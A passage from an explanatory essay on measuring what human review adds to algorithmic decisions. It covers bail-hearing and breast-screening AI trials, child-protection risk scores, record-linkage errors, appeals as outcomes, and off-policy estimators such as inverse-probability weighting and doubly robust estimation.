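The derivation treats *G* as equal in both groups. Suppose the judge made the same bail decisions with and without the printout, but closer supervision kept ten more released people out of trouble. False negatives would fall by ten and correct releases rise by ten. The formula would give 20 errors prevented, although no bail decision had changed.

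Hanson told the researchers that he had become better at guessing the hidden scores. If so, some of his decisions without the printout benefited from the tool, and the trial would understate any value the advice had. Restricting the analysis to first arrests excludes people whose scores he might have remembered from an earlier hearing, but not the effect of what he had learned about the tool in general. A statistical test on the trial data found no evidence of effects between cases, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the researchers who ran the test acknowledged it might be too weak to detect them.

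Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt to a tool over time. Someone who sees advice in half their cases may never learn to rely on it, or to ignore it, as much as someone who sees it every day. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of cases. Some decision-makers always get the advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered dates. That would have been hard in Dane County because one man heard most of the cases.

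Adaptation is less of a problem for the estimate of review's effect. The algorithm's recommendations don't depend on what the judge has learned, so the bounds remain valid for his behaviour during the trial. They might not hold once he sees a printout at every hearing and perhaps begins to defer to it.

Missing records could also bias the comparison. Greiner and colleagues had no data on arrests outside Wisconsin, or on arrests in the state's other counties that led to no charges. Each missing arrest makes a signature bond look like the right decision when, by the researchers' definition, it was wrong. This favours the more lenient side, which in Dane County was the judge.

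### When cash bail changes nothing

Ben-Michael and colleagues' definition of an error ignores whether cash bail would have changed what the person did. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), accounts for this by dividing people into three groups. Whatever the judge decided, "safe" people would not offend and "risky" people would, while "preventable" cases would offend only if released.

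The distinction matters a great deal in Dane County. Danser and colleagues estimate that cash bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. They suggest that the printout may have failed to improve outcomes partly for this reason and partly because the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people very well.

If the 5% figure is roughly right, most people who would offend on a signature bond would also offend after getting cash bail. If the judge overrode the algorithm to impose bail on such a person, his decision counts as a caught error under this method, even though it prevented no crime. If he overrode it to release them on a signature bond, that counts as an introduced error, even though bail would have made no difference. Most of the judge's overrides in Dane County were towards leniency, so the method may well understate how much good they did.

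## The case for parallel readings settled by experts

Diagnostic researchers usually compare a person with an algorithm by having both judge every case, each without seeing the other's answer. The institution acts on the safer of the two results, and experts or further tests settle the disagreements. A person still reads every case, so nobody loses the protection of review.

Each case also serves as its own control. In a lottery, one group may happen to contain more of the hard cases, but here the person and the algorithm judge the same ones. A paired study can therefore use fewer cases.

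Breast screening suits this design because many programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram and can add an algorithm as another reader. The safer choice is to *recall* the woman for further imaging and, if doubt remains, a biopsy, which shows whether she has cancer. The design is harder to use in a bail hearing, where neither choice is clearly safer because needless cash bail and mistaken release both do harm.

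*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa et al., 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of this kind. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The readers flagged 6,002 women, the panels recalled 1,716 of them, and 269 had cancer.

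### Counting errors from disagreements

When two readers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. In the invented example of 10,000 cases, the algorithm makes 320 errors. If a person now judges every case without seeing the algorithm's output, the two might disagree in 400 cases. If experts side with the person in 230 of these and with the algorithm in 170, the person made 60 fewer errors than the algorithm. The 9,600 cases where they agree don't affect that difference, as in the Dane County comparison.

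If the institution follows the experts in every disagreement, and the experts are always right, it prevents 230 errors and introduces none. The person also made the algorithm's other 90 errors. Nobody would notice those because agreement doesn't prompt a check, so the study gives the net figure but not the capture rate.

Parallel reading with a panel prevents the 230 errors, but ordinary review may prevent a very different number. An ordinary reviewer sees the algorithm's output first and may defer to it, and no panel checks the reviewer's overrides. An institution that uses ordinary review would probably catch fewer than 230 errors and introduce some of its own.

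Separate readings also let researchers work out what different combinations of readers would have done. ScreenTrustCAD compared four, including the AI as the only first reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed 17 ways of using an AI system on the same 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Most of the 17 were simulations, which assume that radiologists would read the same way under the new arrangement. They might not, for example if they knew that an algorithm had replaced their colleague.

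### Keeping the readings independent

The human readers must not see the algorithm's result before they record their own. Otherwise, when they agree with it, the record won't show whether they were following the evidence or the algorithm. Any errors they accept because of the algorithm's influence will be recorded as agreements and never reach the experts.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied radiologists who did see the first result. Four radiologists read mammograms from 220 women, with marks showing what a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had found suspicious. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52 of the readings, and the second reader missed it too in 32 of those. Some of those cancers may have been too faint for anyone to find. Without a blind reading by the same radiologists,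 we can't tell how many they missed because the first reader had missed them.

Seeing the first result doesn't always make second readers more likely to agree with it. When the researchers compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person. The number of disagreements in such a study therefore depends partly on what second readers believe about the first reader.

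De Vries and colleagues avoided this problem by withholding the AI's result until the radiologists had made their final decision through the routine process. They then released it only if the AI had flagged a woman the radiologists had decided not to recall.

### Settling the disagreements

The experts who settle disagreements, a step called *adjudication*, should not know which verdict came from the algorithm. In ScreenTrustCAD they did know. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared mammograms that only one of the three readers had flagged:

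| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled by the panel | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4% of recalls) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22% of recalls) |

The panels recalled women a third as often when the flag came from the AI, yet those flags led to twice as many cancer detections. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, since many of the AI's false alarms could have been easy to dismiss. But the 2023 paper suggests that panels tended to dismiss AI flags because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. If so, the trial understates how many cancers the AI could find.

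Hiding from adjudicators which opinion came from the AI can be difficult. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 British readers adjudicated disagreements in pairs. The AI's marks appeared on the images and the human reader's opinion on paper, so the pairs always knew which was which. Sossavi and colleagues hid the source in half their readings by showing every mark as the same plain box. Another study could show its adjudicators both opinions in that form.

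Researchers also need to write down what counts as the right answer before adjudication starts. Without a fixed standard, a panel's judgments can drift, as those of the attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. Warren and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the mammogram. For women young enough to be invited back, they required a later normal mammogram before counting the first one as normal. This standard doesn't depend on the panel's opinion, so researchers can use it to tell when the panel was wrong.

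*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study of 15,356 women, used a weaker standard. It counted a woman as cancer-free if tests found no cancer or if the panel recommended no tests. So if the panel wrongly dismissed an AI flag, the correct flag would count as a false alarm.

The rules should also say what happens when the experts can't agree. The German panels had three members (two readers and a programme director), so a majority was always possible on a yes-or-no question. A pair can deadlock, in which case the simplest rule in screening is to recall the woman.

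An algorithm can create much more adjudication work. When Warren and colleagues replaced the second human reader with AI, the number of cases needing adjudication rose from 891 to 2,158 at one London centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 at another, which already adjudicated every recall. They estimated that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44%, assuming that an adjudication takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn that replacing the second reader may simply move the work to the adjudicators. The extra reviews were quicker in Aberdeen. Radiologists there re-examined 1,345 mammograms because only the AI had flagged them, and 63% of these reviews took no more than 30 seconds.

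### The AITIC trial

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested whether a screening programme could stop reading its lowest-risk examinations. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, who published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, included 31,301 women who attended routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Each woman's examination went through two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it independently without AI. In the AI strategy, software called Transpara first scored its risk from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 passed as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support.

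The trial followed up recalls from both strategies. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, gives these results:

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers the other strategy missed | 24 | 54 |
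| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False alarms | 4.2% | 4.8% |

Both strategies found 174 of the 252 cancers, so the comparison depends on the 78 that only one of them found. The AI strategy found 54 of these and the other strategy found 24, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Overall, the AI strategy found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%).

The AI strategy also recalled 14.8% more women. It failed on this measure because the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a relative increase of no more than 5%. The percentages imply about 190 extra false alarms alongside the 30 extra cancers. Nearly all the change in detection and recall came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. Both rates stayed stable in *tomosynthesis*, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture.

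Radiologists in the AI strategy saw the software's assessment, so the trial compared two complete ways of running a screening programme. Radiologists had also read every examination that led to one of the AI strategy's 228 cancer detections, so the 30 extra cancers do not measure the effect of human review. Some of the disagreement would probably have occurred without AI, since two pairs of radiologists won't always recall the same women.

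The 19,917 examinations that the AI passed as normal are more informative about review, because the standard strategy shows what human readers would have added if the AI's verdict would otherwise have been final.

### What human reading of the passed examinations achieved

Radiologists found 11 cancers in the 19,917 examinations that the AI had passed. The AI strategy missed another 13 in examinations that the AI had sent to radiologists, who did not recall the women. Two radiologists read each passed examination, making 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer found. In the higher-risk examinations, the same standard reading found 187 cancers in 22,768 readings, or about 122 readings for each cancer.

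De Vries and colleagues cite an average reading time of 59 seconds for a routine mammogram. At that speed, finding one cancer among the passed examinations would take about 60 hours. The real time in Córdoba was probably longer, because many of the examinations used tomosynthesis, which gives radiologists more images to review.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. The workload reductions for each type of imaging imply that human reading found about one cancer per 2,000 readings in tomosynthesis and one per 11,000 in two-dimensional mammograms, though the second figure is based on only two cancers. With only 11 cancers in total, the overall figure of 3,600 readings per cancer is also uncertain, and the long-run number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,000 to 7,300. Still, a programme that wanted to drop some human reading would have better grounds for starting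 with two-dimensional mammograms.

These readings also led radiologists to recall healthy women. OncoDaily gives the number of false alarms only for each strategy as a whole, so it can't be set against the 11 cancers. The same calculation is possible for ScreenTrustCAD and the German study, by subtracting the results of the AI as sole first reader from those of all three readers together:

| | AITIC | ScreenTrustCAD | Lehnen and colleagues |
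|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations the AI passed | 19,917 | 52,419 | 14,133 |
| Cancers that only radiologists flagged | 11 | 23 | 13 |
| Human readings per cancer | 3,600 | 4,600 | 2,200 |
| False alarms from those readings | Not separated | 832 | 401 |
| False alarms per cancer | Not separated | 36 | 31 |

If the ratio in Córdoba was similar, the 11 cancers came with roughly 340 to 400 false alarms. That is only a guess, because AITIC's AI passed 64% of examinations and the other two systems passed more than 90%. In ScreenTrustCAD and the German study, a human panel also judged every mammogram that the AI flagged, so their figures show what independent human reading added to an AI working with a panel. An AI that could recall women by itself would have produced many more false alarms, leaving human review more errors to correct.

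Human reading of the passed examinations caused many more errors than it prevented. No screening programme would weigh these errors equally, since a missed cancer can kill and a false alarm usually means some worry and another appointment. But even if the readings cost nothing, they would be justified only if a programme considered finding one cancer to be worth more than 30 false alarms.

The kind of cancer matters too. In the German study, four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed. Nine of these were invasive, and all nine belonged to a group that tends to grow slowly. The numbers are small, but counting cancers alone could undervalue the radiologists' contribution. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that programmes should keep their human readers.

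### When the experts are wrong

Adjudicators often have the same training as the readers they are checking and may miss the same things. In Aberdeen, adjudicators' extra reviews of AI-flagged mammograms led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 cancers. In four of those 11 cases, adjudicators had already reviewed the same mammograms during routine screening and had not recalled the women.

Warren and colleagues could check their adjudicators' decisions against the women's later outcomes. The pairs correctly rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, or 74%. They also rejected its flags for 93 women who did have cancer. Thirteen of those cancers were found through the original screening, 28 before the next screening, and 52 at the next screening. If the researchers had used the adjudicators' decisions as the reference standard, they would have recorded all 93 flags as AI errors that the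 experts had caught.

The AI shouldn't get full credit for all 93. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. The adjudicators may have been right to see nothing suspicious there, even though the women had cancer elsewhere.

Agreement between radiologists is also weaker evidence than it seems. When both ScreenTrustCAD radiologists flagged a mammogram that the AI had not, the panels recalled 360 women and found nine cancers, or 2.5%. When the AI and only one radiologist flagged it, they recalled 244 women and found 61 cancers, or 25%. A recall means only that cancer is possible, so a low rate doesn't show that the radiologists were incompetent. But two radiologists can find the same harmless feature suspicious, and a second opinion from the AI seems to have been more useful than one from another radiologist.

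Following women to see who develops cancer would expose some of these shared mistakes, but acting on both readings limits what follow-up can show. If only the AI strategy leads to a woman's recall and surgeons remove a tumour, nobody will find out whether it would have caused symptoms before her next screening under standard reading alone. If both strategies pass a woman who develops cancer a year later, both made the same mistake, so her case cannot show which is better. The 2023 ScreenTrustCAD paper acknowledges that its design can't compare reading strategies by the cancers that appear between screenings. The Swedish MASAI trial could make that comparison because it randomly assigned each woman to one strategy.

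## The case for waiting for outcomes

Expert panels can make the same mistakes as the people they check. Some researchers therefore prefer to wait, look up what happened in each case in hospital records, disease registries or court files, and count the harms that a correct decision should have prevented.

Waiting provides a reference standard but not a counterfactual, so an agency still needs two comparable groups, ideally formed by lottery.

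The groups also have to be large, because many errors do no harm and many harms occur without an error. In the invented example, the algorithm alone makes 320 errors in 10,000 cases, and review reduces them to 220. Suppose a quarter of errors lead to a recorded harm, and another 300 recorded harms occur that no decision could have prevented. There would be 380 recorded harms without review and 355 with it, so review would reduce recorded harms by less than 7% even though it reduced errors by 31%.

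### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, four Swedish screening sites randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, a second radiologist read the examination only if Transpara, the software from the AITIC trial, gave it the top score of 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists in the AI group saw every score, along with marks on suspicious areas when the score was 8 or more. The women didn't know which group they were in, so knowing could not affect how quickly they went to a doctor about a lump.

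The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the results in *The Lancet* in January. The counts of interval cancers below follow from their rates, and the workload and detection figures come from Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*:

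| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, given how much reading the AI strategy would save. The upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin, so the strategy met their standard. But the trial can't establish that the strategy prevented any interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70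 fewer to 0.28 more.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not compare human review with no review. In the AI group, the trial removed most of the second readings and gave the remaining radiologists help from the software. With fewer second readings, radiologists may have missed some cancers, while the software's marks may have helped them find others, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

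The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive than the fall in interval cancers. *Sensitivity* here is the share of all cancers known by the end of follow-up that screening had found, or 338 of about 420 in the AI group. Most of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than from the roughly 11 fewer interval cancers.

By the end of follow-up, the AI group had about 65 more cancer diagnoses than the standard group, although random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers. Unless the surplus is due to chance, it consists of cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later or never. Finding a cancer that would never have surfaced is *overdiagnosis*, and treating it only does harm. Hernstrom and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly, that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. But Sánchez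 (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The next round of screening would help settle the question, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the AI strategy merely found them sooner.

Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, either. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 20 to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. At that rate, a reader could fairly have been expected to catch only about 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group.

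### An outcome outside the agency's control

An institution's own records are often a poor source of outcomes because its decisions determine what goes into them. A child protection agency finds injuries mainly in the homes it visits. It also decides which children go into foster care, and it can remove a child to prevent harm, so a rise in removals could be good or bad.

Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this problem in *Better Together?* by using hospital records. In a large Colorado county, teams of social workers decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. Software scored each reported child from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years, and a lottery determined which households' scores the team could see. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams investigated about 30% of the children whether or not they had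 the scores.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, access to the scores reduced hospital admissions for injuries, including emergency visits, by 21%, from 166 to about 132 per 1,000 children. The reduction narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with other hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

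In the agency's own records, by contrast, the share of investigated children found to have injuries rose by five percentage points when the team had seen the scores. This was probably because teams were sending investigators to the right homes more often, but anyone who used those injuries as the outcome would have concluded that the tool hurt children.

Even hospital records aren't completely independent of the decision. An investigator may notice an untreated condition and send the child to a doctor, which adds a hospital visit but no harm. Grimon and Mills had therefore planned to ignore hospital visits in the first 30 days after each report. Because investigations can last 60 days, they also tried ignoring the first 60, and the results barely changed. Parents might also stay away from hospitals for fear of being reported again. If that explained the fall in injuries, visits for minor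 problems should have fallen too, but they did not.

If an investigation stops a parent from hurting a child, the hospital has nothing to record, and the child's file looks the same as that of a child who was never in danger. Outcomes therefore can't show which individual investigations were right, only that one group of children came to less harm than another.

The estimate also depends on the length of follow-up. The January 2025 version of the paper reported a 29% fall in injury admissions, from 210 to 150 per 1,000. It used only the 3,431 children the agency first saw in the trial's first year, so that every child had at least eight months of hospital records. The later version uses all 4,681 children.

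Both choices are defensible. Children who joined late had only a few months in which an injury could appear, and when the trial ended the agency made the scores available for everyone, which made the groups harder to compare. But the researchers acknowledged that they had not planned the first-year restriction in advance. The 21% figure is safer to quote, though it may understate what the tool would achieve over a longer period.

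### Simulating the algorithm alone

Like the Dane County trial, this one randomised advice, so the 21% is not an estimate of what human review achieved. State law requires the agency to investigate some allegations whatever the child's score, which ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills simulated one instead. They supposed that the algorithm would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and worked out the results from the group whose teams had not seen the scores:

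| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Harm as recorded | Harm as recorded, assuming the investigation had made no difference |
| Workers did not investigate | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit, *R* | Harm as recorded |

This is the best case for the algorithm. It assumes that the algorithm's extra investigations help children by an amount *R* and that canceling investigations does them no harm. The researchers tried a range of values for *R*. Workers who had the scores did better than this best case as long as *R* was below one standard deviation of the harm index, but the difference was not statistically significant.

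Part of that result follows from how the simulation is set up. If *R* is zero, the simulated algorithm produces the same harm as was recorded for workers without the scores, so workers with the scores must do better than it by 0.05 standard deviations, which is the trial's main result. The gap narrows only slowly as *R* grows, because about 59% of the children in that group had no hospital visits and an investigation could not have improved their record.

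Grimon and Mills conclude that people and an algorithm together do better than either alone. For harm to children, they have good evidence that the combination does better than people alone, but only suggestive evidence, from a simulation, that it does better than the algorithm alone. The algorithm was also a weak comparison because it used past records and not the allegation that had just come in. Its designers meant it to inform a team that knew about the allegation. Reviewers might add less to a system built to make decisions without them.

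Children who scored 20 but whom the teams decided not to investigate provide better evidence on the workers' judgement. Most such families hear nothing from the agency, so their children's later injuries show fairly directly whether leaving them alone was a mistake. These children came to more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations when the teams had not seen the scores and by 0.1 when they had. A rule forcing the agency to investigate every child who scored 20 would have gained little once workers had the tool.

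### Matching the records

Outcome studies have to connect a decision in one database with an event in another. Grimon and Mills matched children to hospital records by name, date of birth and gender, and estimated that nearly all the matches had at least a 95% chance of being correct. They searched the whole state because families move. If they had searched only the county's hospitals, they would have missed about one visit in seven. They still could not track children who left Colorado.

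Matching can fail in two ways. A *missed match* occurs when a study fails to find a person's record. If the study treats "no record" as "no harm", it then counts an injured person as unharmed. A *false match* joins the records of two different people. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* gives the example of linking a survivor to someone else's death record.

Suppose matching finds a share *s* of the real harms and wrongly attaches a harm to a share *f* of unharmed people. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the recorded rate is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

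recorded difference = (*s* − *f*) × true difference.

If *s* is 80% and *f* is 1%, a true fall in harm from 3.2% to 2.2% appears as a fall of 0.79 percentage points instead of 1. Matching errors that affect both groups equally therefore make review look less useful than it is. Looser matching rules find more of the real harms but also produce more false matches. *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses* compared automated matching with a set of trusted links in rural Tanzania. Under the loosest rule, up to 40% of matches were false, and these false matches weakened the association being studied.

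Matching errors distort the comparison more when they affect one group more than the other. *Reflections on modern methods* makes the general point that bias depends on how matching errors are distributed as well as how common they are. If reviewers telephone claimants and correct misspelt names, matching might find 95% of the harms among reviewed claimants but only 65% among the others. The true rates of 2.2% and 3.2% would then both appear as 2.1%, and review would seem to have had no effect. Matching on the details held before the lottery avoids this.

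Matching also fails more often for some people. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports that it often misses vulnerable and hard-to-reach groups. A lottery spreads these people evenly between the groups being compared, which keeps the comparison fair, but the harms they suffer will still count for less in the result. That matters if the algorithm makes most of its mistakes about them.

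Sometimes the decision itself causes people to drop out of the records. If parents leave the state to escape an investigation, any later injuries to their children go uncounted, and investigations look more effective than they are. Researchers should at least check whether one group loses more people than the other, and recalculate the result assuming the missing people fared badly.

### Appeals

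For a benefits office or a court, the most readily available outcome is often the result of an appeal. Unlike a tumour or an injury, this result is another official's opinion, but on a legal question it may be the best reference standard there is. However, it exists only for decisions that people appeal.

Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 5% of the others do, the tribunal hears 75 appeals. If it always decides correctly, 30 succeed. Counting every unappealed refusal as correct gives an error rate of 3%, while looking only at the appeals gives 40%. The true rate is 10%, which cannot be calculated from the appeal records.

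The same selection affected the court figures for the Board of Veterans' Appeals. It also affects repeat reports of maltreatment, which Grimon and Mills counted as a secondary outcome, because someone has to notice a problem and call the agency again. They found about 5% fewer repeat reports when teams had the scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Appeals are more useful for comparing two randomly formed groups. If review reduces wrongful refusals from 100 to 70 and 30% of those claimants still appeal, successful appeals fall from 30 to 21, in proportion to the fall in errors. The comparison works only if review doesn't change people's willingness to appeal. A letter saying that a member of staff has checked the decision might discourage some claimants. If only 20% of the wrongly refused then appealed, successful appeals would fall from 30 to 20 even if review corrected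 no errors. The letters should therefore be identical in both groups.

Even then, appeals usually reveal errors in only one direction, because claimants don't appeal against money they should not have received. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the reviewer misjudged the file, since the tribunal may have heard evidence that the office never had. An office can check cases that weren't appealed by sending the tribunal a random sample of them, but it would then be relying on expert opinion again.

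### When the wait outlasts the algorithm

The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared almost five years later. Recruitment took 20 months and follow-up another two years. Registries can add to the delay. For an interim analysis, Lång and colleagues had to go through the records of recalled women by hand because the regional cancer registry was behind schedule.

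Programmes can use early results while they wait for outcomes, but those results may mislead. In March 2025, Hernstrom and colleagues reported that the AI strategy had found 29% more cancers per woman screened. A programme that inferred a similar fall in missed cancers would have overestimated the benefit, since interval cancers turned out to be only 12% less common, and possibly no less common.

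Meanwhile, the software had changed. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, note that version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, the month MASAI's follow-up was due to end. They ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%.

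The share of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, but 23 of the 200 cancers had gained the top score and 24 had lost it. Under MASAI's rules, a second radiologist reads exams that score 10, so many of these women would have had a different number of human readers. Doctors had diagnosed the Norwegian cancers years before, so Larsen and colleagues could test the new version without waiting again. Their method shows which cancers the new software scores too low, but not how many of those a radiologist who sees the new scores would still catch.

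## The case for using logged decisions

Some researchers want to evaluate human review from old records, as Larsen and colleagues did with the newer version of Transpara. If an institution has stored its cases, the algorithm's outputs, the final decisions and at least some outcomes, an analyst can try to estimate what would have happened if the institution had always followed the algorithm. This can be done without withholding review from anyone, and without waiting for outcomes if the cases are old enough.

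Statisticians call this *off-policy evaluation*. A policy is any rule for making decisions, and the aim is to estimate the results of one policy from records made under another. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website owner who wants to know how much a new way of choosing adverts would earn. The site's logs show whether each visitor clicked on the advert they saw, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

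Logs of human review have the same kind of gap. They show the result of following the algorithm only when the reviewer lets its output stand. For overrides, the analyst has to estimate that result from other cases.

### Reweighting the cases that reviewers left alone

Suppose a lender's algorithm recommends approving 1,000 loans. Reviewers check all of them and refuse 180. Of the 820 people who get a loan, 56 default. The lender wants to know how many would have defaulted if it had approved all 1,000.

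Scaling up the default rate of the approved loans gives about 68, but that is too low if the reviewers refused riskier people. The log suggests they did:

| | Regular income | Irregular income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended approval | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers approved | 720 (90%) | 100 (50%) | 820 |
| Approved borrowers who defaulted | 36 | 20 | 56 |

Reviewers approved half the applicants with irregular incomes, so each one they approved represents two applicants. They approved 90% of the applicants with regular incomes, so each of those represents 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. The estimate is therefore 36 / 0.9 + 20 / 0.5 = 80 defaults.

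This method is *inverse-probability weighting*. For *n* cases, its general formula is

estimated rate = (1/*n*) × sum of (*k* / *q*) × *y*.

Here *y* is the recorded result of a case (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), *k* is 1 if the reviewer kept the algorithm's output and 0 if not, and *q* is the probability that reviewers would keep the output in a case with the same recorded details. In the example, the formula gives 80 / 1,000, or 8%.

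By this estimate, the reviewers prevented 80 − 56 = 24 defaults, a capture rate of 30%. The other 156 of their 180 refusals were errors, because they turned away people who would have repaid. Overall, the reviewers added 132 errors. The reviewers would still be worth having if a default costs the lender more than 6.5 times as much as losing a good customer.

### Adding a model of the outcome

The lender could instead train a model on the approved loans and use it to predict each applicant's risk of default. Dudík and colleagues call this the *direct method*. If the model predicts a risk of 5% for people with regular incomes and 12% for the others, it predicts 40 + 24 = 64 defaults in total. That is too low because the model underestimates the risk for people with irregular incomes.

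The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two methods. It starts with the model's prediction for every case, then uses the cases with known results to correct it:

estimated rate = (1/*n*) × sum of [*m* + (*k* / *q*) × (*y* − *m*)],

where *m* is the predicted risk if the lender follows the algorithm. Among the 100 approved applicants with irregular incomes, the model predicted 12 defaults and 20 occurred. Each of the eight extra defaults counts twice, which adds 16 to the model's 64 and gives 80 again.

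If the model had been right and the probabilities wrong, the corrections would have averaged out to zero and the answer would still have been 80. The estimator needs only one of its two parts to be accurate. If both are wrong, the estimate will usually be wrong too, though it may be closer than either part would get alone. If the lender also mistakenly put the approval rate for irregular incomes at 80% instead of 50%, the doubly robust estimate would be 74, compared with 65 from weighting alone and 64 from the model alone.

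In web advertising, software chooses the adverts, so a company may know the exact probability of each choice. A lender doesn't know how likely a reviewer was to refuse a particular applicant, and has to estimate that probability from past decisions. That makes weighting less reliable for human review than for the problems Dudík and colleagues had in mind. Even in automated systems, according to *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), the known problems include noisy estimates, inaccurate confidence intervals and conclusions that depend on the choice of estimator.

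### Where reviewers always override

All these methods need *overlap*, which means that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each decision being compared. Suppose the reviewers refuse everyone who has ever been bankrupt. The log then contains no borrowers with a past bankruptcy to represent the applicants who were refused for one, and the weight would be one divided by zero. A doubly robust estimate for these applicants would rely entirely on the model, which was fitted only to people who were never bankrupt.

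The estimate is also unreliable when reviewers rarely approve a type of applicant. If they approve one bankrupt applicant in 100, each approved borrower represents 100 applicants, and a single default adds 100 to the estimate.

Cases that reviewers never override pose no problem for the estimate, because the log already shows what happened when they followed the algorithm. The log has few or no such outcomes only where reviewers always or nearly always override, and those are probably the cases where they are most confident that the algorithm is wrong. An analyst can leave these cases out, but the estimate may then miss the overrides that do the most good.

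### What the reviewer knew

Suppose a reviewer phones an applicant's employer, learns that the firm is about to close, and refuses the loan without recording why. The analyst will assume that this applicant was as likely to repay as approved applicants with the same income and credit history, even though most of them worked for firms that were not about to close.

*Hidden confounding* occurs when something missing from the log influenced both the decision and the outcome. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that standard estimators are then biased, because they can't separate the effect of the decision from the effect of the hidden factor. The doubly robust estimator is also biased, since both its parts use only recorded information.

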